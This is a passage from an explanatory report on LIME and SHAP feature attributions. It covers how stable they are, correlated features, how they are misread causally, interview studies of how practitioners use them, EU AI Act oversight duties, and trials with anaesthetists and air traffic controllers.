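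| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

Grouping ages hardly affected the forest's accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.914 with exact ages and at least 0.909 with grouped ages. An engineer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the change was harmless, although it had altered most people's SHAP scores for age.

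In the last column, Patel used "large" for any change bigger than 95% of those between reruns. KernelSHAP's reruns were very similar, so even a small change could count as large. Even with three ranges of equal width, the typical change in age's score was about two percentage points of probability, and with ten ranges it was about a tenth of a point. In every condition, the top three features typically stayed the same, so the changes would not have mattered to a reader who wanted a shortlist, but someone who used the scores to tell a customer how much their age had counted would have given a different answer.

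LIME's scores varied so much between runs that the variation could have hidden a real effect, so its low ratios do not show that it is more reliable than SHAP. SHAP's scores must also add up to the model's output, so any change in the output has to appear in them, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. For KernelSHAP, Patel proved that grouping the ages is the same as explaining the original model with a rounded age and rounded background data. The forest therefore received a different input, so part of the change in SHAP's scores was faithful to the model.

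LIME's software groups numbers into four ranges by default. Patel switched this off because LIME would otherwise have grouped the ages even in the comparison with exact ages. Two teams using LIME on the same model can get different scores if only one has changed this setting.

### A study in which LIME and SHAP agreed

Pandey, Singh and Pathak (2026) give a much more favourable result in *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*. Their system looks for stolen passwords and keys on Amazon's cloud service by scoring each action on eight features, such as the reputation of the internet address and the time of login. They report that LIME and SHAP agreed on the three most influential features in 91.4% of 500 high-risk cases.

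The paper does not define "agreed". It could mean the same three features in any order, which is a feature agreement of 1, or the same three in the same order. The paper adds that most disagreements occurred when two features, device trust and the rate of requests, had nearly equal SHAP scores. On average these ranked fourth and third, so a swap between them would count as a disagreement under either definition. Agreement by chance would be rare, since two random lists of three features out of eight would contain the same three 1.8% of the time, and in the same order 0.3% of the time.

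However, the two methods explained different models. LIME explained an Isolation Forest, which detects unusual records without needing labelled attacks, while SHAP explained XGBoost, a tree ensemble trained on labelled examples. The figure therefore cannot show whether LIME and SHAP agree about the same prediction. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, could have explained the Isolation Forest too.

The data also made agreement likely. All 8,500 records were synthetic, and Pandey and colleagues assigned the labels using a risk score that was mostly a weighted sum of the eight features. The three features with the highest weights in that sum also had the highest average SHAP scores. A program that named these three for every case might have matched both methods often, but Pandey and colleagues did not test this. The COMPAS and news models were not trained on labels from such a simple rule, which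 may explain much of the contrast with Krishna and colleagues' results.

### Correlated features in SHAP

SHAP explanations of the same prediction can still disagree when the program computes every score exactly, because absent features can be filled in by either the marginal or the conditional method. For example, a model might return $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data, as when two columns record the same blood test. Both features have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 for the patient in question.

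| Features known | Output if absent values are drawn independently | Output if they are drawn given the known feature |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | **1** | **0.5** |
| **Score of $x_2$** | **0** | **0.5** |

The versions differ only when the program has the value of $x_2$ but not $x_1$. If it draws $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, it gets the average output, 0, so $x_2$ scores 0. If it draws $x_1$ given that $x_2$ is 1, then $x_1$ must also be 1, and the output is 1. Whichever feature is added first then accounts for the whole change in output, and since each comes first in half of the orders, each scores 0.5.

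Independent drawing (the marginal approach) shows which inputs the model uses. Conditioning on the known feature shows how much knowing that feature tells us about the model's output. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used a similar example to argue that only the marginal approach is right for explaining a model. They treated the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. On this view, an engineer measuring the effect of one input should set it and let the others vary as they usually do, even if the values would move together in the real world.

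Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice depends on the purpose. They gave an example for each side. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and simulated applicants replaced their features with average values, starting with the one that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal scores. This was almost certain to happen, because for a linear model the marginal score of a feature is

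$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean. That is exactly how much the output changes when the applicant replaces the feature with its average.

In the other example, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The researchers found more of the 40 genes with the conditional scores, because these also gave credit to genes that the model had ignored. The marginal scores also improved when the researchers used a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes.

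Chen, Janizek and colleagues also trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, but the conditional approach still gave body mass index a score because it was correlated with waist size and other inputs. A bank could use the conditional approach to check whether a model that never receives an applicant's sex still depends on it indirectly. An engineer who did not know which approach produced the scores might wrongly conclude that the model used sex as an input.

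The marginal approach also has a weakness, because its scores depend partly on inputs that never occur, such as a patient whose two copies of one test differ. Since $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, a model that returns $3x_1 - 2x_2$ gives the same output for every real patient as one that returns $x_1$. The marginal scores accurately describe each formula, but they change from 1 and 0 to 3 and −2, while the conditional scores stay at 0.5 and 0.5. Galinkin (2022) warns in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that someone can also deliberately build a model that makes such explanations misleading.

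An engineer may choose between definitions without realising it. Since version 0.47, TreeSHAP in the SHAP library has used background data if the engineer supplies them and the trees' training counts if not, so leaving out the background data can change the scores of correlated features.

### Why neither version shows what causes an outcome

Suppose the outcome in the example is recovery from an illness. The marginal score of 1 for $x_1$ doesn't mean that changing $x_1$ would help a patient recover. The real cause might be $x_2$, or something unmeasured that affects both features. The conditional scores of 0.5 don't identify the cause either. Both kinds of score describe a model's output, and a model can predict well from features that don't cause the outcome.

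Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article on the SHAP library's website, that a feature's SHAP scores can differ from its causal effect. They simulated 10,000 subscribers, so they knew the true effect of every feature, and trained a model to predict who would renew. According to the SHAP scores, subscribers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug had no effect on renewal, and encountering one made renewal slightly less likely. People who needed the product used it more, reported more bugs and renewed more often, but need was not one of the model's features. A company therefore could not use these scores to predict how adding or fixing bugs would affect renewals.

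The error in advertising's scores was harder to spot, because the scores were positive and looked sensible, but its true effect was zero. Advertising was correlated with how much people used the product and how recently the company had upgraded it, and the model used it as a proxy for both. The SHAP scores did match the true effect of the economy, which was independent of the other features.

Researchers make this mistake too. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, 2024) examined 150 business papers that had used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. In their simulations, the scores often failed to match the true relationships and sometimes had the wrong sign. The formula above shows one reason for SHAP's errors. If a higher income makes renewal more likely, $\beta_i$ is positive, but a customer with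 a below-average income gets a negative score. Someone who read that score as the effect of income would get the direction wrong. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using the scores to propose hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

### Language models

Engineers can apply the same methods to language models by treating each word, or each part of a prompt, such as the instructions or an attached document, as a feature. If the model writes an answer instead of choosing a label, they also need a number to explain, which can be the probability the model gives to its original answer or a measure of how similar its answer to each altered prompt is to the original.

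The scores can help diagnose known errors, as they did in 2026 for the phishing detector that relied on the formatting of emails. They are less reliable for working out how to change a model's output. Galinkin describes an experiment in which people edited hotel reviews to make BERT, an early language model, less confident in its classification. LIME's explanations did not help them, but the coefficients of a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT did.

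The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of parts. A prompt with eight parts has 256 subsets, so an engineer can compute exact Shapley values in about nine minutes if each run takes two seconds. If every word of a 2,000-word prompt is a feature, the number of subsets has more than 600 digits, and the program has to take a sample. With 1,500 subsets, as in Patel's experiment, the runs would take 50 minutes one after another, and the model would have to read about 1.5 million words to explain one answer. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. If the model picks its words at random, its answers to the same prompt vary between runs, which adds noise to the scores.

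Larger parts also make the altered prompts more natural. Removing single words can leave a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning, but a prompt with one document removed is still an ordinary prompt. Documents can duplicate each other, however, just as $x_2$ duplicated $x_1$. If two documents both contain the fact that the model needs, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a test that leaves out one document at a time would score both at zero. Shapley values give each half the credit. An engineer who then deleted one, expecting the answer to get worse, would see no change.

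## Who uses the explanations inside companies, and how well they read them

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations, including the driver-video company, about explanation tools. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use such tools, and they described what they would want from one. The other thirty or so, from about twenty organisations, described how their organisations already used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most.

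The data scientists without explanation tools mainly wanted help with their own work. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether new data had drifted from the training data. Some also needed reasons to give customers who complained, and those in finance had to get internal risk and legal reviewers to approve every model.

Among the organisations that used explanations, feature attribution was the most common technique and Shapley values were its most common form. Machine-learning engineers were the most common readers, and they mostly used the scores to check a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight example deployments. Engineers received the explanations in five, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three.

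These three cases complicate the paper's main conclusion, that explanations serve engineers rather than "end users". Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as someone who receives a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which includes a loan officer. Elsewhere they use the term for people affected by the model, such as the loan applicant. The interviews are good evidence that explanations rarely reached the people affected, but weaker evidence that explanations rarely reached operators. The eight examples are a selection, so they don't show how often operators received explanations either.

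Some operators were asking for explanations at the time. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies. The technology chief of a healthcare company said that physicians using its lung cancer model almost always wanted its predictions explained. A data scientist in healthcare said that physicians would rather know what they could change about the patient. LIME and SHAP scores cannot show this because they do not measure causes.

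### Why organisations held explanations back

Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as the correct explanation, and the computed explanations often differed from it. Some asked an expert to check each explanation before showing it to users. According to Bhatt and colleagues, part of the difference arose because models had learned spurious correlations.

An engineer can use an odd explanation to improve a model before release. For example, an explanation showed that the newsgroup classifier gave weight to the word "Posting", which was a reason to investigate and retrain it. A loan officer who sees an equally odd explanation after release can't repair the model and still has to decide about the applicant.

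Slow computation was another obstacle. An insurance company wanted to show each driver which past customers had most influenced that driver's quote. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction, but they took too long to compute. When they did finish, they often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone. TreeSHAP is fast, but LIME and KernelSHAP can also be slow.

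Three organisations raised privacy concerns, because explanations can help an outsider learn about the model or the people in its training data. Many organisations were also unclear about what they wanted explanations to achieve. One research scientist said that senior managers had strongly promoted explanations, and that in some places people came to provide them only to meet a requirement.

### A company that explains credit decisions

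One company in the interviews helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists first train a model until it is accurate enough, and the institution's risk analysts stress-test it. Loan officers and other decision-makers check the model's outputs and decide whether to override them. The company then computes Shapley values, which the risk analysts review before launch to make sure the model relies on the features a person would use.

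In this sequence, the decision-makers choose whether to override an output before the company has explained it. They have access to the explanations, but Bhatt and colleagues don't report whether seeing them changed any decisions. The clearest use of the explanations is in the risk analysts' review, which checks the model as an engineer would.

Customer support staff can also use the scores to tell people what went into a decision. They see each feature's share of the total, ignoring signs,

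$$s_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

together with the sign of its score. For the fraud alert in the first section, the new device and the foreign address would each get 44% and the large amount 11%. The shares would be the same if all three scores were ten times smaller, so a customer could not tell whether the features had changed the output a lot or hardly at all.

In the paper's example, a customer is told that age decided 55% of the outcome and was positively correlated with it. But the sign of a SHAP score does not show the direction of a correlation, as the earlier example of a customer with below-average income illustrates.

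The company preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues link this to LIME's random sampling and its sensitivity to settings. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that LIME was "highly volatile" because its results differed greatly between runs. The data scientist got consistent results from SHAP but did not think consistency was enough.

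LIME's instability is a good reason to avoid it for credit decisions, since two customers with the same details could get different explanations. A mismatch between LIME's explanations and intuition is a weaker reason, because the model itself may be at fault.

### Eleven data scientists and six hidden problems

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied how well data scientists understand these explanations in three stages. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six of these problems into an exercise that used the same 1994 census records and income prediction task as Patel's experiment.

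Eleven data scientists from a large technology company worked through the exercise. Five used SHAP plots of a tree ensemble. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve for each feature. A GAM needs no separate explanation method, because its plotted curves show exactly how each feature affects the output. Both models were roughly 90% accurate.

| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Participants who noticed |
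|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | A tenth of high earners had their age replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Weekly hours came in bands such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 of 11 |
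| Too few examples | A question asked for improvements based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 of 11 |

Most participants recognised the last two problems, which they could do from general knowledge of machine learning. The first four were faults in the data, and participants noticed them only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the questions named the affected features and Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

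The replaced ages made the model's predictions jump at 38. One participant with the GAM saw this and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A participant with SHAP ran a statistical test on the data, found that the result agreed with the SHAP plot about age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the test used the same corrupted ages as the model, so the agreement was not evidence that the ages were right.

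Some participants trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available. One admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. Every participant had a tool, so the exercise can't show whether they would have found more or fewer problems without one.

### A survey with scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Participants saw ready-made plots and had a tutorial to consult. About half saw the real plots, while the rest saw plots in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa.

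The survey asked participants to describe what the axes of each plot represented. One axis always showed a score, such as the SHAP value. These are the results for that axis, with SHAP and GAM users combined:

| Description of the score axis | Plot of one prediction | Plot of one feature | Ranking of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
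| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

Many participants thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. Some of those who copied the axis title may have understood more than they wrote, since the survey took 44 minutes on average and they had little reason to write a careful definition. But about half gave a wrong answer, and haste is less likely to explain those answers.

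Participants also answered four multiple-choice questions about the plots. GAM users answered more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. The GAM plots may have been easier because they show the model itself, while readers of a SHAP score have to understand averages over subsets of features and a background dataset.

Participants who saw the manipulated plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the drop was larger with the GAM than with SHAP. However, Kaur and colleagues found no significant difference in how ready participants thought the model was for deployment. Across all four groups, about two-thirds rated its readiness above neutral, 14.2% rated it neutral and 18.3% rated it below neutral.

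Many participants justified a high rating by their experience or by the model's performance figures. They had some reason to, since the model was fairly accurate and the manipulation had changed only the plots. Others invented a story to fit the plots. One person who saw manipulated SHAP plots wrote that it made "actual sense" for a college education, a full-time private-sector job, marriage and being white to indicate a high income.

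People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. Training might help, but Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and experienced people may differ in other ways. However, one participant with four years of experience saw manipulated plots and reported nothing suspicious.

### What later surveys found

SHAP has since become a standard tool in finance. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority (2024) surveyed 118 firms, three-quarters of which used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method, and SHAP was one of the two most popular, at 64%. The regulators did not ask who read the explanations. A third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood the technology.

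Interviews suggest that specialists are still the main readers. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Umm-e-Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists used LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal audiences, but had no standard method for end users. Ten of the 14 struggled to communicate with people outside the field. Some built their own dashboards or translated the results into business terms.

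In the 42 interviews for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one practitioner reported using explanations in production to increase trust. Others distrusted the tools because their explanations did not always make sense, and one chose an interpretable model for a regulated application instead.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked with language-processing models, most of them in industry. Eight used SHAP and seven used LIME. Their most common goal was to justify predictions to users and clients, whereas debugging dominated in 2020. But 11 of the 15 said their methods were not good enough for their purposes. They reported that slow explanations made systems harder to use in real time and that their usual methods were impractical for large language models. The interviews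 ended in September 2024, so they don't cover the latest models.

The most recent survey suggests a broader intended audience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Feature attribution was again the most common type. Participants could name several audiences, and 62% named machine-learning specialists, 50% experts in other fields and 29% people with no expertise. These figures describe intended audiences rather than actual users, and only six participants worked in industry.

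In the same survey, participants more often chose a method because it was easy to use (53%) or popular (47%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of explanations. The same share, including some of the same people, had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Even so, three-quarters said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

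That last figure deserves caution, because Kaur's participants were also confident while missing most of the faults. Surveys and interviews can't detect this kind of mistake, yet they supply most of the evidence about industry practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how practitioners try to build AI responsibly. Of these, 106 used interviews, but only two ran controlled experiments and only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, as Kaur and colleagues did with their 11 data scientists.

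The newer studies show that companies use SHAP widely but still struggle to explain its results to others. They don't show whether engineers have become better at reading the plots, because none of them repeated Kaur's test. Their questions also differed from those of Bhatt and colleagues, so the results can't show how much the share of operators who receive explanations has changed.

### What the EU AI Act requires

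The European Union's AI Act will require some operators to be able to interpret a model's outputs. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a system must enable its overseers to:

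- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly. It does not mention LIME or SHAP or require a feature attribution for every prediction, though a provider could offer SHAP plots as an interpretation tool. Most participants in Kaur's study could not describe a SHAP or GAM plot correctly, even though they had machine-learning experience and a tutorial. A provider who gives the same plot to a loan officer would need better evidence that the officer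 understands it.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in an amendment that took effect on 27 July. The new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, which can include medical devices, it is 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*). Under a more general duty that already applies, organisations that provide or use AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it.

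The Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Under that category, a bank will have to make sure the people overseeing its loan model can interpret the outputs, but it will have no such duty to the analysts who review its fraud alerts.

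## Explanations during live work: anaesthetists and air traffic controllers

Anaesthetists and air traffic controllers are less able to pause and work out what an explanation means, because the patient's condition or the traffic keeps changing while they read. A loan officer can usually put an application aside while doing this.

### Predicting low blood oxygen with Prescience

Hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the blood, can cause infections, abnormal heart rhythms and cardiac arrest. Anaesthetists monitor a patient's oxygen saturation continuously during an operation, but the monitor shows a fall only once it has begun. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, posted in 2017 and published in a journal in 2018) describes Prescience, a system designed to warn them earlier.

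Before an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that the patient's oxygen saturation will fall to 92% or lower at any point during the procedure. During the operation, it estimates the risk of such a fall in the next five minutes. The model that makes the five-minute predictions is an ensemble of 1,242 decision trees. The researchers trained it on about eight million moments from minute-by-minute records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals.

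A tree ensemble needs a fixed list of inputs, but readings in an operating theatre arrive at irregular times. The researchers therefore summarised each series of readings with three moving averages, in which the weight of a reading halved every six seconds, every minute or every five minutes. This gave the model both the latest value and the recent trend. With drug doses, diagnoses and other details, the model had 3,905 inputs.

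The records also reflect what the anaesthetists did to prevent hypoxaemia. The model therefore predicts what will happen under usual care, so a patient may have a low predicted risk only because anaesthetists normally treat the patient's condition promptly. Lundberg and colleagues hoped that explanations would help doctors recognise when a prediction depended on their own actions, but they did not test this.

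### From 3,905 inputs to a few coloured bars

Nobody could read 3,905 scores during an operation, so the researchers treated all the inputs from one series of readings as a single feature and computed one Shapley value for it. For example, the moving averages of oxygen saturation and a measure of its recent variation shared one score. The program filled in missing features with values from 20 records that summarised the training data. It calculated only the terms with the largest weights in the Shapley formula and stopped when the estimate was stable enough. An explanation took less than five seconds on the researchers' server.

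The scores were in log-odds. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the screen could show each feature as a multiplier:

$$\frac{\text{current odds}}{\text{typical odds}} = \prod_i e^{\phi_i}$$

In the paper's example, a high body mass index (BMI) multiplies the odds of hypoxaemia by 1.9, and a low tidal volume, the amount of gas the patient exhales per breath, multiplies them by 1.4. A normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75, and all other factors together multiply them by 1.2. The combined result is 2.4 times the normal odds.

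The anaesthetist saw purple bars for features that raised the risk and green bars for those that lowered it, with labels on the largest. A more detailed chart placed these bars side by side over the course of the operation. In one recorded case, the predicted risk rose suddenly, and the chart showed a drop in tidal volume as the main reason. The patient later developed hypoxaemia.

An anaesthetist has to know the typical risk to judge how urgent the warning is, because the multiplier alone does not give the patient's actual risk. Multiplying the odds by 2.4 raises a typical risk of 1% to about 2.4%, but raises a typical risk of 30% to about 51%.

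### Five anaesthetists and replayed operations

The researchers tested Prescience on a website that replayed data from operations that were not in the model's training data. Five practising anaesthetists judged 198 cases before surgery and 523 moments during surgery, using a slider to estimate each patient's risk compared with normal. Three anaesthetists had Prescience's help with one half of the cases and the other two had it with the other half, so nobody judged the same case both with and without help.

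The moments during surgery were chosen to be difficult. The patient's oxygen saturation had been at least 95% for ten minutes, so the current reading gave little warning of a fall. Saturation then either fell to 92% or lower within five minutes or stayed at 95% or higher for another ten. About a third of the moments came before a fall, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

The results below are AUROC values (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

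| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time during the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| In the next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Both improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The researchers calculated this by resampling the cases rather than the anaesthetists. The gain therefore probably didn't depend on which cases they chose, but five anaesthetists are too few to show how much others would benefit.

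Lundberg and colleagues estimated that anaesthetists in the United States could anticipate another 2.4 million episodes a year with Prescience. They assumed that anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with its help. The University of Washington said in its 2018 announcement that anaesthetists could "anticipate and prevent" that many, but the test gives no evidence about prevention, because the anaesthetists estimated risks without treating anyone.

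### The missing group

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, pointed out that the test could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk score. The anaesthetists saw both with Prescience's help and neither without it, and no group saw the risk score without the explanation.

An anaesthetist who ignored the coloured bars and copied Prescience's risk onto the slider would have scored 0.83 before surgery and 0.81 during it, better than the anaesthetists did with Prescience's help. The risk score alone could therefore account for the whole improvement.

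The explanations might still have helped by persuading anaesthetists to accept scores they would otherwise have ignored, or done harm by giving them reasons to override good scores. When the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, but the study had no group that saw scores without explanations, so it could not show whether the explanations made this more or less common. Later experiments with clinicians and fraud analysts did include such a group.

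The test also didn't measure whether explanations help anaesthetists choose a treatment, which seems to be where they would be most useful. Su-In Lee, the paper's senior author, told the University of Washington that anaesthetists had asked for reasons because they were not satisfied with just a prediction. Knowing that tidal volume is the problem might help an anaesthetist choose a treatment even if it does not improve their estimate of the risk. An experiment could test this by asking anaesthetists what they would do next and timing their decisions.

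### From recorded cases to real operations

In 2018 the University of Washington said that Prescience was not quite ready for operating rooms and that the team planned to improve its interface. Lundberg and colleagues had called for trials during live operations. Other researchers have continued to work on the same problem using past records. Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model for children on such records in *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*.

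The review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes a randomised trial of a different warning system, which used 23 features of the arterial pressure wave to predict low blood pressure. Patients spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure when anaesthetists had the system, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. This is much stronger evidence than a replayed test, because the trial measured what happened to patients. But it compared the whole warning system with standard care, so it does not show whether an explanation adds anything to a warning.

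### Explaining a take-off delay to controllers

Air traffic researchers have compared LIME and SHAP directly. In the European project ARTIMATION, a model predicted how late a flight would take off, which matters for managing airport and airspace capacity. The researchers explained the model's predictions with LIME, SHAP and DALEX, a software package that can explain a prediction by adding features one at a time in a single order. Each explanation was a bar chart, with red bars for factors that increased the predicted delay, green bars for factors that reduced it and a blue bar for the final prediction.

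Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that controllers (ATCOs) preferred DALEX and judged it more usable, but criticised all three methods for not showing how the features were relevant to operations. A feature can strongly affect a forecast without being useful to a controller. If the time of year added four minutes to a predicted delay, for example, the controller could do nothing about it.

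The evaluation was an "offline validation" with nine participants, not a test during live work, according to *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*, a project report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website. The evaluation measured how acceptable and usable the participants found the explanations. It does not show whether controllers would plan better with a SHAP or LIME chart than with the predicted delay alone, or whether they could read the chart while handling traffic.

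### A heatmap of safe routes

ARTIMATION also built a tool for a more urgent task, keeping aircraft apart. When two aircraft were on course to pass too close, an algorithm tried many route changes and proposed the best one. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested the tool in a simulator with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students near the end of their training. One version showed only the proposed routes, and the other added a heatmap with green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would come within seven nautical miles of another.

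Unlike a SHAP or LIME heatmap, this one showed the alternatives the algorithm had considered and whether each was safe. A controller could see, for instance, whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

Participants were more willing to use the tool with the heatmap (p = 0.048), and electrical recordings of their brain activity indicated a lower mental workload (p = 0.034). The heatmap did not significantly change how much they thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.62). In interviews, the experienced controllers preferred the version without the heatmap because they feared the heatmap would clutter the display and hide critical information.

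The lower workload is encouraging, but the heatmap may have reduced it either by helping participants understand the proposal faster or by leading them to check it less carefully. Cartocci and colleagues analysed questionnaires, interviews and brain activity, none of which shows whether participants made safer or faster decisions. The workload result also came from a single scenario with each version, after a warm-up.

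Another European project, MAHALO, found that showing controllers more about how a solution worked made no overall difference to acceptance, agreement or workload. Fennedy and colleagues report that the project compared a plain proposed route, a diagram of the possible solutions, and the same diagram with a table of what the system was doing, when, how and why. Conformance, or how closely the advice matched a controller's own way of solving conflicts, did matter.

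Researchers can measure operators' performance in industrial control rooms, but to test whether explanations help, they have to vary the explanations separately from the rest of the system. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people with training in chemical engineering worked in a simulated control room, in four equal groups with different levels of support, from ordinary alarms to an AI decision-support system. This design can show whether the AI system as a whole improves performance, but not whether its explanations do.

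### When controllers want a reason

Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then considered 11 goals, such as checking safety, resolving a disagreement with the system or writing a report.

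All eight wanted an explanation when writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the system, or to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Seven did not need an explanation when they already agreed with the advice, and only half wanted one when they disagreed. Some said they would simply reject the advice and use their own solution.

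Controllers therefore wanted explanations most for work that can wait until the traffic has passed. They tended to rank reports and conversations with supervisors as the least important of the 11 goals and safety as the most important, although the differences were not statistically significant. They were discussing an imaginary system and might want different things from a real one.

For live use, the controllers suggested short messages that they could turn on and off, or a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. One controller wanted the explanation at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* similarly proposes that operators in cockpits, control towers and airports start with a brief explanation and ask for more detail if they have time. Showing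 explanations on request keeps the display clear, but an operator who wrongly agrees with the system may never ask for them.

### Scores that change while the operator reads

Prescience takes five seconds to calculate a result, which is fast enough for a five-minute forecast, but the anaesthetist still has to read it before it is out of date. SHAP makes this harder because a feature's score can change even when the feature's value stays the same.

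Suppose a simplified model compares each patient with a reference patient who has a normal BMI and a normal tidal volume. A high BMI alone adds 0.2 to the log-odds of hypoxaemia, a low tidal volume alone also adds 0.2, and the two together add 1.0. A patient with a high BMI has a normal tidal volume at first, but then it falls. These are the multipliers on the screen:

| Feature | Before the fall | After the fall | After the fall, compared with the same patient a minute earlier |
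|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 1.22 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Tidal volume | 1.00 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Total change in odds | 1.22 | 2.72 | 2.23 |

The patient's BMI has not changed, but its multiplier rises from 1.22 to 1.65 because SHAP divides the joint effect of BMI and tidal volume equally between them. The anaesthetist sees two equal bars, although only tidal volume has changed. If the program instead uses the patient's own readings from a minute earlier as background data, SHAP attributes the whole effect to tidal volume. The anaesthetist can then see what has just gone wrong, which is the urgent question, but can no longer see that the patient's BMI makes the fall in tidal volume more dangerous.

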